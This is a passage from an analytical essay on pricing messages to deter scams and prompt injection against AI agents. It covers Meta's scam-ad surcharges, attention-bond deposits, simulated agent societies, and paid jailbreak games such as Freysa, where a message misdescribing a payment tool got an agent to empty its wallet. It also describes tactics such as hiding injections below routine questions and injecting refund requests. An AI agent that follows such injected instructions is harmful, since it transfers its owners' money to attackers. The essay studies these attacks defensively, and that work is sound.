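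If the figures for the narrower group are right, its advertisers paid about 0.13 cents per view. That is 160 times what Storm earned per email sent, though the comparison overstates the gap, because every paid view put the ad on somebody's screen, while an email sent may never be seen. The totals are more informative. Suspected fraudsters spent 35 times as much on Meta's ads in a year as Rao and Reiley thought all the world's spammers and their merchants took in. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had together been spending $67 million a month. People who spend that much on advertising presumably expect to take in more.

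Horwitz tested how hard it was to become one of these advertisers. The test ads offered a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Horwitz told three agencies that the ads would break Meta's rules. The agencies still opened accounts, charging a slightly higher commission and a sign-up fee of $30 or less, payable in cryptocurrency. The ads reached more than 20,000 people within a week and prompted over three dozen inquiries. Horwitz had planned to spend about $300, so each inquiry cost roughly $8, or $11 with the sign-up fees.

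Mike Lavery, a former Canadian army officer featured in the Reuters articles, lost about $28,000 to a cryptocurrency scam. At $11 per inquiry, a fraudster would break even by making that much from one inquiry in 2,500. If one inquiry in 100 led to such a loss, each person who saw the ad would be worth about 50 cents to the fraudster, more than 30 times what Horwitz budgeted per person. The rate of one in 100 is only a guess, but it illustrates how a fraudster who gains that much from a victim could pay a much higher price and still profit.

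The table applies the break-even formula to an average sale from the Storm study and to a fraud the size of the one against Lavery. It gives the success rate at which each sender would just cover the fee, ignoring all other costs.

| Fee per message | Pharmacy sale worth $98 | Fraud worth $28,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 2.8 million |
| $1 | 1 in 98 | 1 in 28,000 |
| $10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2,800 |

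Fraudsters who pay for access need a reasonable success rate as well as a large gain, and they get it by choosing their victims or winning their trust. At Storm's rate of one success in 12.4 million emails, even a $28,000 fraud would earn only 0.23 cents per email, and a one-cent fee would stop it.

### Charging suspects more

Meta bans an advertiser only if its software puts the probability of fraud at 95% or higher. In 2024 it began charging more to advertisers who look suspicious but fall below that threshold. Advertisers bid for space in an auction, and a suspected fraudster now has to pay more than an honest competitor to win. Meta calls these surcharges "penalty bids" in internal documents.

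According to Stone, tests in the following months found that scam reports fell and total ad revenue fell slightly. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that a higher price reduces fraud. But Stone gave no figures, and user reports are a rough measure of fraud. Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, which gives users little reason to keep reporting them.

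Charging suspected scammers extra in an ad auction can also reduce the number of scam ads without making any scam unprofitable, because honest shops win more of the ad slots. An AI agent would benefit in the same way if it read the highest-paying messages first and didn't reach the end of its queue. If the agent reads every message that comes with a fee, honest senders can't displace a scammer, so the surcharge helps only if it exceeds what the scammer expects to gain.

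At least one large advertiser seems to have absorbed the surcharge for a while. In 2024, Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze, then one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices. Meta charged the company higher prices and kept selling it ads, though it told Reuters that it later ended the relationship.

Entry fees look even weaker against accounts that spend heavily. In May 2025 Meta's staff examined 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had bought $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, an average of $35,000 each. A $30 sign-up fee, as in Horwitz's test, is less than a thousandth of that average.

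The surcharge also gives Meta revenue from the fraud it is meant to discourage. Reuters reports that in early 2025 the team vetting suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, though Stone said this was not a hard limit. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with a higher legal risk, almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost. An inbox operator that keeps the fees would face a smaller version of the same conflict, since every attacker it blocks is a paying customer. The conflict is milder if the fee goes to the recipient, who also bears the loss when an attack succeeds.

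Measures other than price had larger effects. In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese ad revenue. After Meta disbanded the team, the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. In Taiwan and Singapore, where the law requires advertisers to prove who they are, identity checks immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in Meta's own tests.

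Taiwan also threatened to fine the platform, Meta, $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits there, and Meta then verified its advertisers. Taiwan's digital ministry reports that investment scam ads fell by 96%, although the government had also introduced its own scanning system and a portal for complaints. Taiwan only had to make the fines larger than Meta's profit, whereas setting a fee to deter senders would have required estimating what each fraudster stood to gain.

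### A badge that anyone could buy

Payment becomes more dangerous when recipients take it as evidence of honesty. Twitter used a blue checkmark to distinguish a celebrity's or journalist's real account from imitations. After Twitter became X, anyone could get the badge by paying for a subscription. In *Renting credibility*, a post for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) point out that X kept the badge's appearance when it changed what the badge meant.

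The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 over its paid "verified" badge and two transparency failures. The Commission found that X sold the badge without meaningfully checking who was behind the account (Law Society of Ireland, *X's €120 million fine a first under DSA*, 2025). It concluded that the badge deceived users and increased their exposure to scams, including impersonation (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). X called the investigation "incomplete and superficial" in a statement quoted by The Record.

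X appealed in February 2026, and the appeal was still going ahead in July, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). By then X had changed the badge's label from "verified" to "premium". The Commission accepted a plan from X in July, but MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) describes it as covering the other two breaches, which concerned X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

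Scammers may profit from buying the badge, though a finding of deception doesn't establish how many did. Suppose that a badge costs $10, that a scammer sends 1,000 messages from the account before losing it, and that each victim is worth $500. The badge pays for itself if it raises the success rate by one victim per 50,000 messages. In the break-even formula, the badge raises the attacker's chance of success as well as the cost, so selling it can make otherwise unprofitable fraud worthwhile.

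The badge would be less useful to a scammer if it required proof of identity. Meta sells businesses a badge that combines an identity check with better customer support, for up to $349.99 a month. The check gives other users information that the payment can't, because a scammer can earn back the price but has more trouble producing a real identity that survives complaints. However, consultants hired by Meta found that advertisers in China use AI tools to generate false documents in case Meta asks for them.

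An AI agent could make the same mistake as X's users if its instructions or software label paid messages as "verified" or "trusted". A label such as "the sender paid $1" would be accurate and give the agent no reason to believe anything else in the message.

### Paying with someone else's money

If an attacker pays with stolen funds that cost only a share *s* of their face value, the break-even fee rises from *pV* − *c* to (*pV* − *c*)/*s*. For the attack worth $50 per message, stolen funds that cost ten cents on the dollar raise the break-even fee to $500.

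An attacker who uses a stolen card to pay for a message can leave the recipient worse off than if the message had been free. When the real cardholder complains, the payment company normally takes the money back from the recipient, often with a handling charge on top. Accepting only cryptocurrency avoids this because nobody can reverse the payment, which may be one reason Horwitz's agencies insisted on it. But it doesn't help the owner of a stolen wallet, and it shuts out customers who don't have a cryptocurrency wallet.

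An attack could finance itself if AI agents have wallets. Suppose each hijacked agent holds a balance *B*, and the attacker spends all of it on messages to other agents at a fee *f* per message. That pays for *B*/*f* attempts. If a share *p* of them succeeds, each hijacked agent leads to *pB*/*f* more, so the attack spreads if the fee is below *pB*. With $40 in each wallet and a 1% success rate, any fee under 40 cents lets the number of hijacked agents grow without the attacker spending any more of their own money. A daily spending limit of $1 would lower that threshold to one cent if owners discover the hijacking within a day.

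A stolen account can be worth more than stolen money because people trust its owner. Lavery lost the $28,000 to someone who had taken over the Facebook account of a former colleague, a recruiter for the Canadian air force. The recruiter reported the theft at once, and friends sent Meta more than 100 reports, but the account stayed up for over a month. At least four other colleagues lost money. The police traced C$65,000 (about $45,000) of the victims' money to Nigeria.

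If the recruiter had 1,000 contacts, the thief made around $45 per contact. A $1 fee for each would have taken about 2% of the proceeds. The thief probably wouldn't have paid even that, because the contacts knew the recruiter and would have been unlikely to charge.

### Fraud that the price kept out

Meta's figures cover only the fraudsters who were willing to pay for ads. If advertising had been free, there might have been a few more scam ads or a hundred times as many, and the documents don't show which. The Storm study, by contrast, measured only what spammers earned when sending was almost free, and a fee would have changed what they sold and to whom.

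Meta's platforms allow a rough comparison of paid and unpaid scams, because people can also post and send messages there without paying. A December 2024 presentation estimated that users met 22 billion unpaid scam attempts a day, such as false classified ads and dating profiles, in addition to the 15 billion scam ads. Paid ads therefore made up about 40% of the total, which suggests that charging a price doesn't by itself drive fraud away. But advertisers also get things that other users don't, such as help in finding receptive people, so a scammer may treat the price of reaching that audience as an ordinary business expense.

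A good test would raise the price for a random half of suspected scammers and compare the number of victims in the two groups. It would also have to check whether fraud moved elsewhere. After Taiwan began to require identity checks, Meta found that its software showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries instead. A firm that charges people to message it might see fewer attacks because the attackers have turned to firms that don't charge. That would benefit the firm, but total fraud might not fall as much if every firm charged.

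### Cheaper tailoring

AI has made it much cheaper to personalise phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into giving up a password or money. The cost in the 2025 test by Carlini and colleagues works out to at most 0.02 cents per email the model searched. A tailored phishing email should cost about as much to write as a tailored injection of similar length, which cost 0.01 cents in 2026.

That is still too expensive for ordinary spam, since 0.01 cents is 13 times what Storm's pharmacy campaign earned per email.

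A fee changes this calculation. Suppose an attacker has $1,000 to spend, and a generic phishing email works once in 1,000 tries. Tailoring an email makes it 4.5 times as likely to work, as in Herley's example. It costs ten cents per email, which pays for a model to first read 500 of the victim's emails or public posts. Sending costs $80 per million emails, as it did in Storm's time.

| | Generic emails | Successes | Tailored emails | Successes |
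|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | 12.5 million | 12,500 | 10,000 | 45 |
| $1 fee | 1,000 | 1 | 909 | 4 |

Without a fee, the attacker does far better by sending generic emails to everyone than by tailoring them. With a $1 fee, tailoring raises the cost of each email by only a tenth, so it is well worth doing. The fee prevents nearly all the harm the attacker could have done with $1,000, but it also gives the attacker a strong reason to research each victim.

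Advertisers can already get some of this help for free. When Horwitz placed the test ads, Meta's Advantage+ software generated ten alternatives, with AI-generated people of different ethnicities and lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" It offered to run them all and direct the money to whichever worked best. Horwitz declined, but a fraudster who accepted would learn which version earns the most per dollar, and so could afford a higher price.

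The attacker's budget isn't fixed either. If each success in the example is worth $500, the four tailored successes bring in about $2,000, twice what the attacker spent. The attacker can use that money to pay the fee for twice as many emails in the next round.

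## Refundable deposits in theory and in simulated agent societies

Loder and colleagues proposed an attention bond, a deposit from a stranger that the recipient can decide to keep after reading the message. It is meant to cost a thief more than an honest customer. In BU Today's *How to kill spam dead in its tracks*, Marshall Van Alstyne, who worked on the proposal, suggested a two-cent deposit. The recipient's internet provider would hold it, and the sender could reuse it if the recipient didn't claim it.

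### What each sender expects to lose

Suppose each sender posts a deposit φ, which an honest sender loses with probability *h* and an attacker loses with probability *a*. The average loss is then *h*φ for an honest sender and *a*φ for an attacker. If recipients keep 1% of deposits from customers and 99% of those from attackers, a $60 deposit costs a customer 60 cents on average and an attacker $59.40.

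The customer stays as long as *h*φ is at most *w*, the most that the customer will pay to be read. The attacker leaves once *a*φ exceeds *pV* − *c*, the break-even fee. A deposit that does both exists if

*pV* − *c* < *w* × *a*/*h*

For a flat fee, the right-hand side is just *w*. In the example, *a*/*h* is 99, so a firm whose customers will pay a dollar could use a deposit to deter attackers who expect up to $99 per message. The targeted attack on the invoice agent is worth $50 per message. Any deposit between about $51 and $100 would make that attack unprofitable and still keep those customers, which no flat fee could do.

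The result depends on how well the recipient can tell attackers from customers after reading their messages. If the recipient keeps only half of the attackers' deposits and wrongly keeps 5% of the customers', *a*/*h* falls to 10, and the firm can deter only attacks worth less than $10 per message.

A recipient who judges every message correctly may still charge welcome senders more than unwelcome ones. In the model of Loder and colleagues, a selfish recipient collects from each type of sender, on average, half the difference between the most that sender could gain and the message's value to the recipient, both net of costs. Suppose an advertiser stands to gain up to $1 and wastes five cents of the recipient's time, while a job applicant stands to gain up to $100 and is worth $1 to the recipient. The recipient would aim to collect about 53 cents from the advertiser and $49.50 from the applicant.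 Unwelcome senders are sure to pay more only if the difference in what the messages are worth to the recipient is larger than the difference in what the senders could gain.

### Why a deposit might beat a perfect filter

Loder and colleagues argue that the deposit can do better than an imaginary filter that costs nothing, makes no mistakes and blocks every message the recipient would rather not read. If a message wastes three cents of the recipient's time and is worth nine cents to the sender, the filter blocks it, but the sender could pay the recipient five cents to read it and both would gain. Van Alstyne (2007) repeated the claim for a wider audience in *Curing Spam*.

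The comparison can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose a message is worth between 0 and 10 cents to its sender and between −14 and +2 cents to the recipient after the cost of reading, with all values equally likely and sending free. The recipient keeps every deposit. The model then gives these averages per potential message:

| | Messages delivered | Recipient's gain | Sender's gain | Total gain |
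|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 100% | −6 cents | 5 cents | −1 cent |
| Perfect filter | 12.5% | 0.13 cents | 0.63 cents | 0.75 cents |
| Deposit the recipient would choose (8 cents) | 20% | 0.4 cents | 0.2 cents | 0.6 cents |
| Deposit with the highest total (6 cents) | 40% | 0 cents | 0.8 cents | 0.8 cents |

The recipient would choose an eight-cent deposit, which gives it three times the gain of the perfect filter. But that deposit is too high to maximize the total gain, which falls below what the filter achieves. The paper acknowledges this kind of overcharging, yet it gives the same condition for beating the filter for both the recipient's deposit and the lower one that maximizes the total. Under the paper's own equations, the recipient's deposit always yields three quarters of the highest possible total, so the condition is correct only for the lower deposit.

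The recipient keeps every deposit in this part of the model, so a fee paid to the recipient would work just as well. The advantage over the filter comes from the payment, and it exists only when the sender gains more than the recipient loses. A thief can't gain more than the firm loses, so a perfect filter would be better than any deposit against injections that steal money.

### Recipients who keep every deposit

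After reading a message, the recipient has little reason to return the deposit. Loder and colleagues point out that a recipient could keep it and still let the sender write for free from then on, but they suggest several reasons to give it back. A refund shows the sender that the recipient is interested, and a reputation for refunds attracts senders who couldn't otherwise afford to write. Recipients may also have to compete for busy senders, and people who expect to write back and forth can avoid the trouble of charging each other. These reasons are weak when a customer has to reach one particular firm about one delivery.

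If kept deposits went to a charity or the government, another option in the paper, the recipient would gain nothing by calling a good message spam, but would also get nothing for reading a bad one. A neutral intermediary could instead settle the deposit. *Refundable Deposits* (2026), a theoretical paper about parties who deal with each other a limited number of times, describes an intermediary that returns deposits according to a rule fixed in advance. For email, the rule would have to depend on something the intermediary can observe, such as whether the recipient replied.

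People could also open inboxes just to collect deposits. *Property rights on your attention* (2006), a blog post about one of Van Alstyne's talks, reports his reply that marketers would avoid such traps by choosing their recipients carefully. The post objects that somebody could set up billions of fake inboxes, each with an invented owner who looks like an ideal customer. AI agents make this easier, since a language model can write the profiles and a sales agent may post deposits without a person checking. The fraud would earn little at two cents per message but would be profitable at $60, so a deposit large enough to deter a targeted attacker is also large enough to attract this fraud.

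In *Attention Bonds* (2008), a post on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, Levine doubts that anyone could process the payments. PayPal handled about 500,000 payments a day at the time, and if one email in a hundred involved a deposit, the system would need about a thousand times that capacity. It would also have to detect and reject fake deposits, including some from banks that confirm a deposit and never pay. Small automatic payments have become easier since then, but the 66 million x402 payments that Ramji and colleagues studied come to about 440,000 a day, fewer than PayPal handled in 2008.

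Levine also notes that a couple of dollars is a large part of a week's spending money for someone writing from an internet café in Ghana or Nepal. A refund doesn't help a person who can't put up the deposit. Attackers, meanwhile, may not be using their own money. *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* (Lim, 2008) warned that hijacked computers could make the scheme unworkable.

### Sixteen thousand agents and too much mail

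Sreedhar and colleagues tested whether deposits help AI agents find each other when unwanted messages overwhelm their inboxes. They simulated ten societies each of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 agents. In each society, 24 agents shared a private interest, and one agent had to find ten of them before its request expired. Each agent could read only a limited number of messages at a time. A language model, usually OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, made the agents' decisions without access to the correct answers or other agents' private information.

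When agents read messages in order of arrival, the request reached none of the relevant agents. The researchers had deliberately set unwanted traffic high enough to produce this result. When agents read messages with deposits first, the request found 60% to 63% of the relevant agents at every society size, and a full group formed in about half the societies. These figures are for requesters that used a topic directory or a matcher that knew whom to contact. A requester that widened its search step by step did worse in larger societies because it could contact at most 1,000 agents.

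Only genuine requests carried deposits in these runs, so a deposit was in effect a perfect label, which makes the steady 60% less impressive. In a related test on a real email network, reading messages with deposits first did as well as reading everything, so the model probably missed the other 40% because it failed to recognise requests that matched an agent's interest. The wording of the instructions also mattered. In an earlier calibration, Claude Sonnet 5, another company's model, found 59% of the group with a careful prompt and 42% with a naive one.

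The model also made far fewer decisions than there were agents. Agents with identical information shared one answer, so a run with 16,000 agents needed only 6 to 23 calls to the model, and one wrong answer affected every agent that shared it. The simulation is therefore better evidence about queues than about how 16,000 separate agents would judge their mail.

A simulated filter that required no payment did nearly as well as deposits. It classified 89% of messages correctly and reached about half the relevant agents under heavy unwanted traffic. Checking a deposit takes less work than filtering a message, but a firm that already has a decent filter would gain much less from deposits than the comparison with arrival order suggests.

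Deposits were also much less useful when agents had to forward requests, because each inbox that ignores deposits can end the chain. In a simulation on an email network of 1,005 people, half the agents read deposits first and the rest read in order of arrival. Direct requests found 42% as many relevant agents as when everyone used deposits, but forwarded requests found only 5% as many. Forwarded requests took 3.7 steps on average when everyone used deposits, and a 42% rate at each step would compound to about 4%.

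### Rivals with deposits of their own

In another test, an agent needed to find one message among 32 but could read only 4, 8 or 16 of them. That message carried a deposit, and so did eight of the others. The researchers compared several ways of choosing what to read, running 100 cases for each combination.

| Reading rule | Found with 4 reads | Found with 8 reads | Found with 16 reads | Tokens per decision with 16 reads |
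|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 9% | 21% | 53% | 753 |
| Deposits first | 39% | 92% | 100% | 371 |
| Closest match to the agent's interests | 49% | 53% | 81% | 598 |
| Model chooses from one line per message | 77% | 79% | 96% | 1,341 |

With 16 reads, deposits gave the best result at about a quarter of the cost of letting the model choose. With four reads, letting the model choose worked far better. Deposits narrowed the 32 messages to nine, and the agent then found the right one about as often as chance would predict. Picking four of the nine at random would succeed 44% of the time and picking eight would succeed 89% of the time, close to the measured 39% and 92%. If 99 other messages had carried deposits instead of eight, an agent with eight reads would find the right one only 8% of the time.

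Senders also lose their deposits when their messages go unread, so with four reads an honest sender would have lost the money in 61% of cases. Crowding therefore raises *h*, the honest sender's chance of losing the deposit, even if the agent judges every message it reads perfectly.

The researchers also tested attackers who adjusted their deposits. Attackers who posted half the required deposit got no priority. When attackers matched it, the agents in effect read messages in order of arrival, which under heavy traffic reaches no honest senders. When attackers doubled it, the agents read no genuine requests. Honest senders in the simulation couldn't raise their own deposits in response. Real senders might, but then the messages with the largest deposits would be read first, and a thief who expects to make $50 from a message can outbid a customer who values theirs at a dollar. An inbox could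 ignore any amount above the required deposit. That would stop attackers from outbidding customers, but they could still flood the inbox with messages that carry the required deposit.

The cost of such an attack depends on whether the deposits are refunded. Suppose an agent reads 20 messages an hour and honest senders post $1 each. An attacker can fill the agent's time by sending 20 messages an hour at $2 each. If the agent keeps the deposits, this costs $960 a day, which a competitor might pay to block the inbox on one important day. If the agent answers each message, even to refuse, the attacker gets the deposits back and can block the inbox indefinitely with the same $40.

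Sreedhar and colleagues used two tasks, scheduling meetings and forming groups, and got all their main results from OpenAI models. The reading rules never changed in response to attacks. No message contained text written to manipulate the model, so the simulation doesn't test prompt injection.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an earlier simulated market without deposits, did include such text. Shopping agents chose between businesses, some of which put fake awards, invented reviews or injected instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulations. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injections often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. All of these models are now old, but the range of results is a reason for caution about simulations that use only one company's models.

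The same study found that shopping agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. If current agents still have some of this bias, a deposit that gets a message read first could also make the agent more likely to accept the offer in that message.

### Who decides on the refund

Under Sreedhar and colleagues' refund rule, an attacker whose injection gets any answer would recover the deposit, even if the injection achieves nothing else. This is an inference from the rules, because nobody attacked the refund decision in these simulations.

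An answer is much easier to get than money. An attacker could ask an ordinary question about a delivery and put the injection below it. A well-defended agent would answer the question and ignore the injection, and the attacker would get the deposit back and could try a different wording. Repeated attempts would then cost almost nothing, and making them expensive is one of the main reasons for charging at all.

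LinkedIn uses a similar rule for messages to strangers. According to LinkedIn's *InMail message credits and renewal process*, subscribers receive a monthly allowance of credits and get a credit back if the recipient accepts, declines or replies to the message within 90 days. If half of a subscriber's messages get a response, 50 credits cover about 100 messages. LinkedIn also prevents a subscriber from messaging the same recipient again until the recipient responds. That would stop an attacker from repeatedly messaging an agent that doesn't reply, but the attacker could keep messaging an agent that politely refuses every request.

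Van Alstyne's version returns the deposit unless the recipient claims it, which is better for honest senders whose messages go unread. But an attacker who hijacked the agent would get the money back without the agent having to reply.

The table shows how much the refund rule affects the attack that succeeds once in 1,000 messages and gains $50,000, assuming a $60 deposit and no other costs.

| Refund rule | Failed attempts that lose the deposit | Successful attempts that lose it | Attacker's expected profit per message |
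|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate judge catches most failed attacks | 99% | 0% | −$9.34 |
| Any answer earns a refund, and the agent answers 90% of messages | 10% | 0% | $44.01 |
| The same, but the firm keeps the deposit if it discovers a theft | 10% | 100% | $43.95 |

For this attacker, almost all the deterrence comes from losing deposits on failed attempts, because losing $60 after stealing $50,000 hardly matters. A firm that wants deposits to deter rare but expensive attacks should therefore not refund deposits for failed attempts. It could keep the deposit whenever the agent refuses a request, but an honest customer who asks for a product the firm doesn't sell would then lose $60.

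Delaying refunds helps more when attacks succeed more often. Suppose each message requires a $60 deposit, and an injection succeeds half the time and steals $100 when it does, for an average of $50 per message. If the firm refunds the deposits on successful attacks and keeps 99% of those on failed ones, the attacker makes an average profit of $20.30 per message. If the firm waits long enough to discover every theft and keeps those deposits too, the attacker loses an average of $9.70 per message.

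A 30-day delay might give the real printing company time to ask why nobody has paid its bill. But the delay ties up honest senders' money. At 10% interest a year, holding $60 for 30 days costs the sender 49 cents. Adding the expected loss of 60 cents from wrongly kept deposits brings the total to $1.09, more than the customer in the example would pay.

A delay also requires someone to settle disputes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that contracts between organisations name arbitrators, set standards of evidence and allow time to cancel high-value commitments. It notes that these measures work only at human speed. An arbitrator's time would cost more than most deposits, so the firm would probably have to automate nearly all of these decisions.

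The firm should at least prevent the agent that reads the message from deciding whether to refund the deposit. If that agent can issue refunds, an attacker can inject a request for one. Such a request may well succeed more often than a request for a payment, because returning a small deposit is a routine action.

A separate model could judge the message instead. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) proposes software that uses a quarantined model context to check incoming messages against the owner's policies and the sender's authority. The same setup could be used to decide refunds. The model would still read the attacker's text and might follow instructions in it, but if it could do nothing except decide refunds, a mistake would cost the firm one deposit.

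Alternatively, the judge could see only a record of what the agent tried to do after reading the message. If the agent tried to pay a new account or forward old emails, the firm could hold the deposit for review, however harmless the message looked. This would catch some injections that would fool a judge who read the message. It would work less well against the false invoice, since paying invoices is the agent's job.

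To judge the invoice, someone has to find out whether the printer changed banks. *PCM* (2026) describes a related problem, in which one agent asks another for a $120 refund and claims that a person has approved it. A digital signature doesn't prove the approval, because an agent can sign a false claim. The paper proposes that messages carry proof of their claims, which the receiving agent can check. If the printer's message came with such proof, the judge could return the deposit fairly. But the firm could use the same proof to decide whether to pay the invoice, and that check would protect the $50,000 as well as the $60.

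## The Freysa game, where players paid to persuade an agent

Unlike the study by Sreedhar and colleagues, the Freysa game tested prompt injection. In November 2024, players paid real money for each message they sent to an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, and the first to persuade it to pay out won everything in the wallet.

### The rules and the result

The agent, Freysa, had one tool for approving a transfer and another for rejecting it, and its instructions were never to send the money, whatever anyone wrote. The organisers, whom CoinDesk describes as unidentified, opened the game on 22 November. The first message cost $10, and the price rose by 0.78% with each message, up to a cap of $4,500, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024). The organisers started the prize pool with $3,000, according to SourcePulse's summary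 of the code, *agent by 0xfreysa*, and 70% of every fee went into it.

Anyone could read the agent's instructions and the game's code. In *0xfreysa/agent*, the software developer Willison (2024) writes that he usually distrusts such contests because they hide the prompt, but he considered this one a genuine test of prompt injection with money at stake.

Within about a week, 195 players had sent 482 messages. Some players posed as security auditors, and others tried philosophical arguments or appeals to emotion. The last message, from a user called p0pular.eth, misdescribed the payment tool so that sending money out looked like accepting a donation. The agent transferred its whole balance of 13.19 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), worth about $47,000.

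### What the players paid

The fee for message number *n* was $10 × 1.0078ⁿ⁻¹. The table uses this formula and adds 70% of the fees to the $3,000 the organisers put in. The last column shows the chance of winning that a message needed to break even.

| Message | Fee | Prize | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $3,000 | 1 in 300 |
| 100 | $22 | $4,100 | 1 in 188 |
| 200 | $47 | $6,300 | 1 in 135 |
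| 300 | $102 | $11,300 | 1 in 111 |
| 400 | $222 | $22,200 | 1 in 100 |
| 482 | $420 | $40,100 | 1 in 95 |

By this formula, players paid about $53,000 in total, or $110 per message. The last 86 messages brought in half of that.

The reported figures are somewhat higher. The last message cost $449.22 according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, $444.36 according to Willison and $443.81 according to CryptoRank. Players paid in ether, so if the code also set the fee in ether, its dollar value would have moved with the exchange rate. That would explain the small differences between reports, the gap between $420 and $449, and about $3,000 of the $7,000 by which the real prize exceeded the formula's. The other $4,000 is unexplained. The prize of $47,316 implies total fees of about $63,000, or an average of $131 per message.

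The average cost per message must have been lower than the $418.93 reported in The Decoder's *Hacker wins $47,000 by tricking AI chatbot with smart prompting*, because 482 messages at that price would have put $141,000 into the pool, three times the actual prize. The figure is almost exactly the formula's last fee, so somebody probably mislabelled it. Fees also never reached the $4,500 given in the same article. That amount was the cap, and the formula would not have reached it until message 788.

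### Why people kept paying

At the reported final fee and prize, a player needed about a 0.95% chance of winning (1 in 105) to break even. One message in 482 succeeded (0.2%). At that rate, a message had an expected value of $98, and the last 185 messages each cost more than $100.

With only one success, the success rate is very uncertain. If every message had the same chance, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 19,000 to 1 in 130. Even 1 in 130 is too low to justify the final fee, so an average message near the end looks like a bad bet.

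But the blog post *Tricking an AI Out of $50,000* reports that players sent messages like "hi" when messages were cheap and tried fake security warnings once they were expensive. Someone with a carefully built injection could reasonably have estimated a 2% chance of success, which would give a $449 message an expected value of $946. The break-even formula uses the sender's own chance of success, and a high fee tends to leave the senders with the best reasons to think their chance is high, along with overconfident ones.

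Players could also rehearse without paying the fee, which applied only to messages sent to the real agent. The code and instructions were public, so anyone could run a copy and try messages on it for almost nothing. SourcePulse notes that the code's description doesn't name the exact model, so a copy might have behaved a little differently. Players probably made more attempts than the 482 they paid for, but nobody knows whether the winner practised.

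Players may also have got back part of their fees. According to answers from the agent that the developers passed on to The Block, 15% of fees went back to players and 15% went to later rounds, but The Decoder reported that the developer got the whole 30%. CoinDesk describes the rebate as tokens bought for players with part of each fee. If players in the first round received tokens worth 15% of what they paid, the last message cost $382 after the rebate and needed a 1 in 124 chance of winning to break even.

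If nobody won, the last person to write would generally get a larger share of the pool as a consolation prize, and the other players would split the rest. But the timer that could end the game started only after 1,500 attempts, which would have cost players about $3.8 million in fees. The consolation prize therefore can't have mattered much to anyone who worked out that cost.

The organisers added only $3,000 of their own money and kept part of every fee, so players as a group were bound to lose money once total fees passed $10,000, or $20,000 with the rebate. People play lotteries on similar terms. The players' willingness to overpay is therefore weak evidence of how criminals would behave, since criminals can stop when an attack no longer makes money.

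### Later rounds with cheaper messages

The organisers cut the maximum fee from $4,500 to $20 for the second round. The Block quotes the explanation that "many humans were scared to message Freysa" because of the cost. The task was similar, 70% of fees again went to the prize, and a player won $12,920 in much the same way as before.

In the first round, a message cost about $120 when the prize reached $12,920. In the second it cost at most $20, so at that prize a player needed only a 1 in 646 chance of winning to break even. Each message added at most $14 to the pool. If the organisers again started it with $3,000, players must have sent roughly 700 messages or more, compared with 482 in the first round. That fits the claim that high prices had put people off. The cheaper messages also led to a smaller theft, but only because players' fees made up most of the prize.

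The third round capped the fee at $200 per message and put 80% of fees into the prize. The organisers kept the instructions secret at first and revealed them over seven days. To win, a player had to get the agent to say "I love you" in a conversation of five messages. At the maximum fee, a conversation cost $1,000, so with a prize of $20,843 a player needed about a 1 in 21 chance of success to break even. Somebody won this round too. The task is less informative about security because a declaration of love is much more natural for a chatbot to write than an order to empty a wallet.

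In February 2025 the fourth round replaced the fee per message with an entry fee. Players paid 0.1 ether, later 0.09, to create an AI "Twin" that competed with other Twins for influence on a private social network. Bankless' *Freysa Act IV* reported over 1,200 Twins and a prize above $200,000 while the contest was still running. Players no longer had to persuade a guard, but they still looked for ways to manipulate the agents. They added instructions to their own Twins' profiles, and there were rumours that a well-known hacker had got into the network, perhaps through the news stories that the Twins read. The organisers hadn't confirmed a breach. If the hacker did get in through the news stories, the entry fee didn't cover that route.

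### Other games with paid attempts

The largest comparable game is King Arthur, which the platform Stormrae (2026) described in a press release. Its agent held a prize pool on Solana, another blockchain, and players bought credits to message the agent. In total, 14,959 participants sent 64,526 prompts. Five participants succeeded and shared just over $28,000.

Stormrae put 70% of credit purchases into the pool. If that 70% exactly covered the prizes, players spent about $40,000, or 62 cents per prompt. The actual price could have been different, since the company may have added its own money or kept some of the pool for later.

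Two other contests apparently charged nothing. In one, held in August 2024, players tried to get a password out of an agent that summarised user feedback. Invariant Labs' *Cracking the Code* (2024) reports more than 15,000 submissions for four prizes of $250. In the other, Gray Swan, which runs contests in breaking AI models, received 1.8 million attempts on agents with 44 forbidden behaviours.

| Contest | Price per attempt | Attempts | Paid to winners | Prize money per attempt |
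|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa, first round | $10 to $449 | 482 | $47,316 | $98 |
| King Arthur | perhaps 62 cents | 64,526 | $28,000 | 43 cents |
| Gray Swan | apparently none | 1.8 million | $171,800 | 10 cents |
| Invariant Labs | apparently none | 15,000 | $1,000 | 7 cents |

The Invariant Labs contest drew about 30 times as many attempts as Freysa for a fiftieth of the prize money. A gap this large suggests that Freysa's fee kept most attempts away, even though the contests also differed in their tasks, publicity and players. One of the attempts on Freysa still took all the money.

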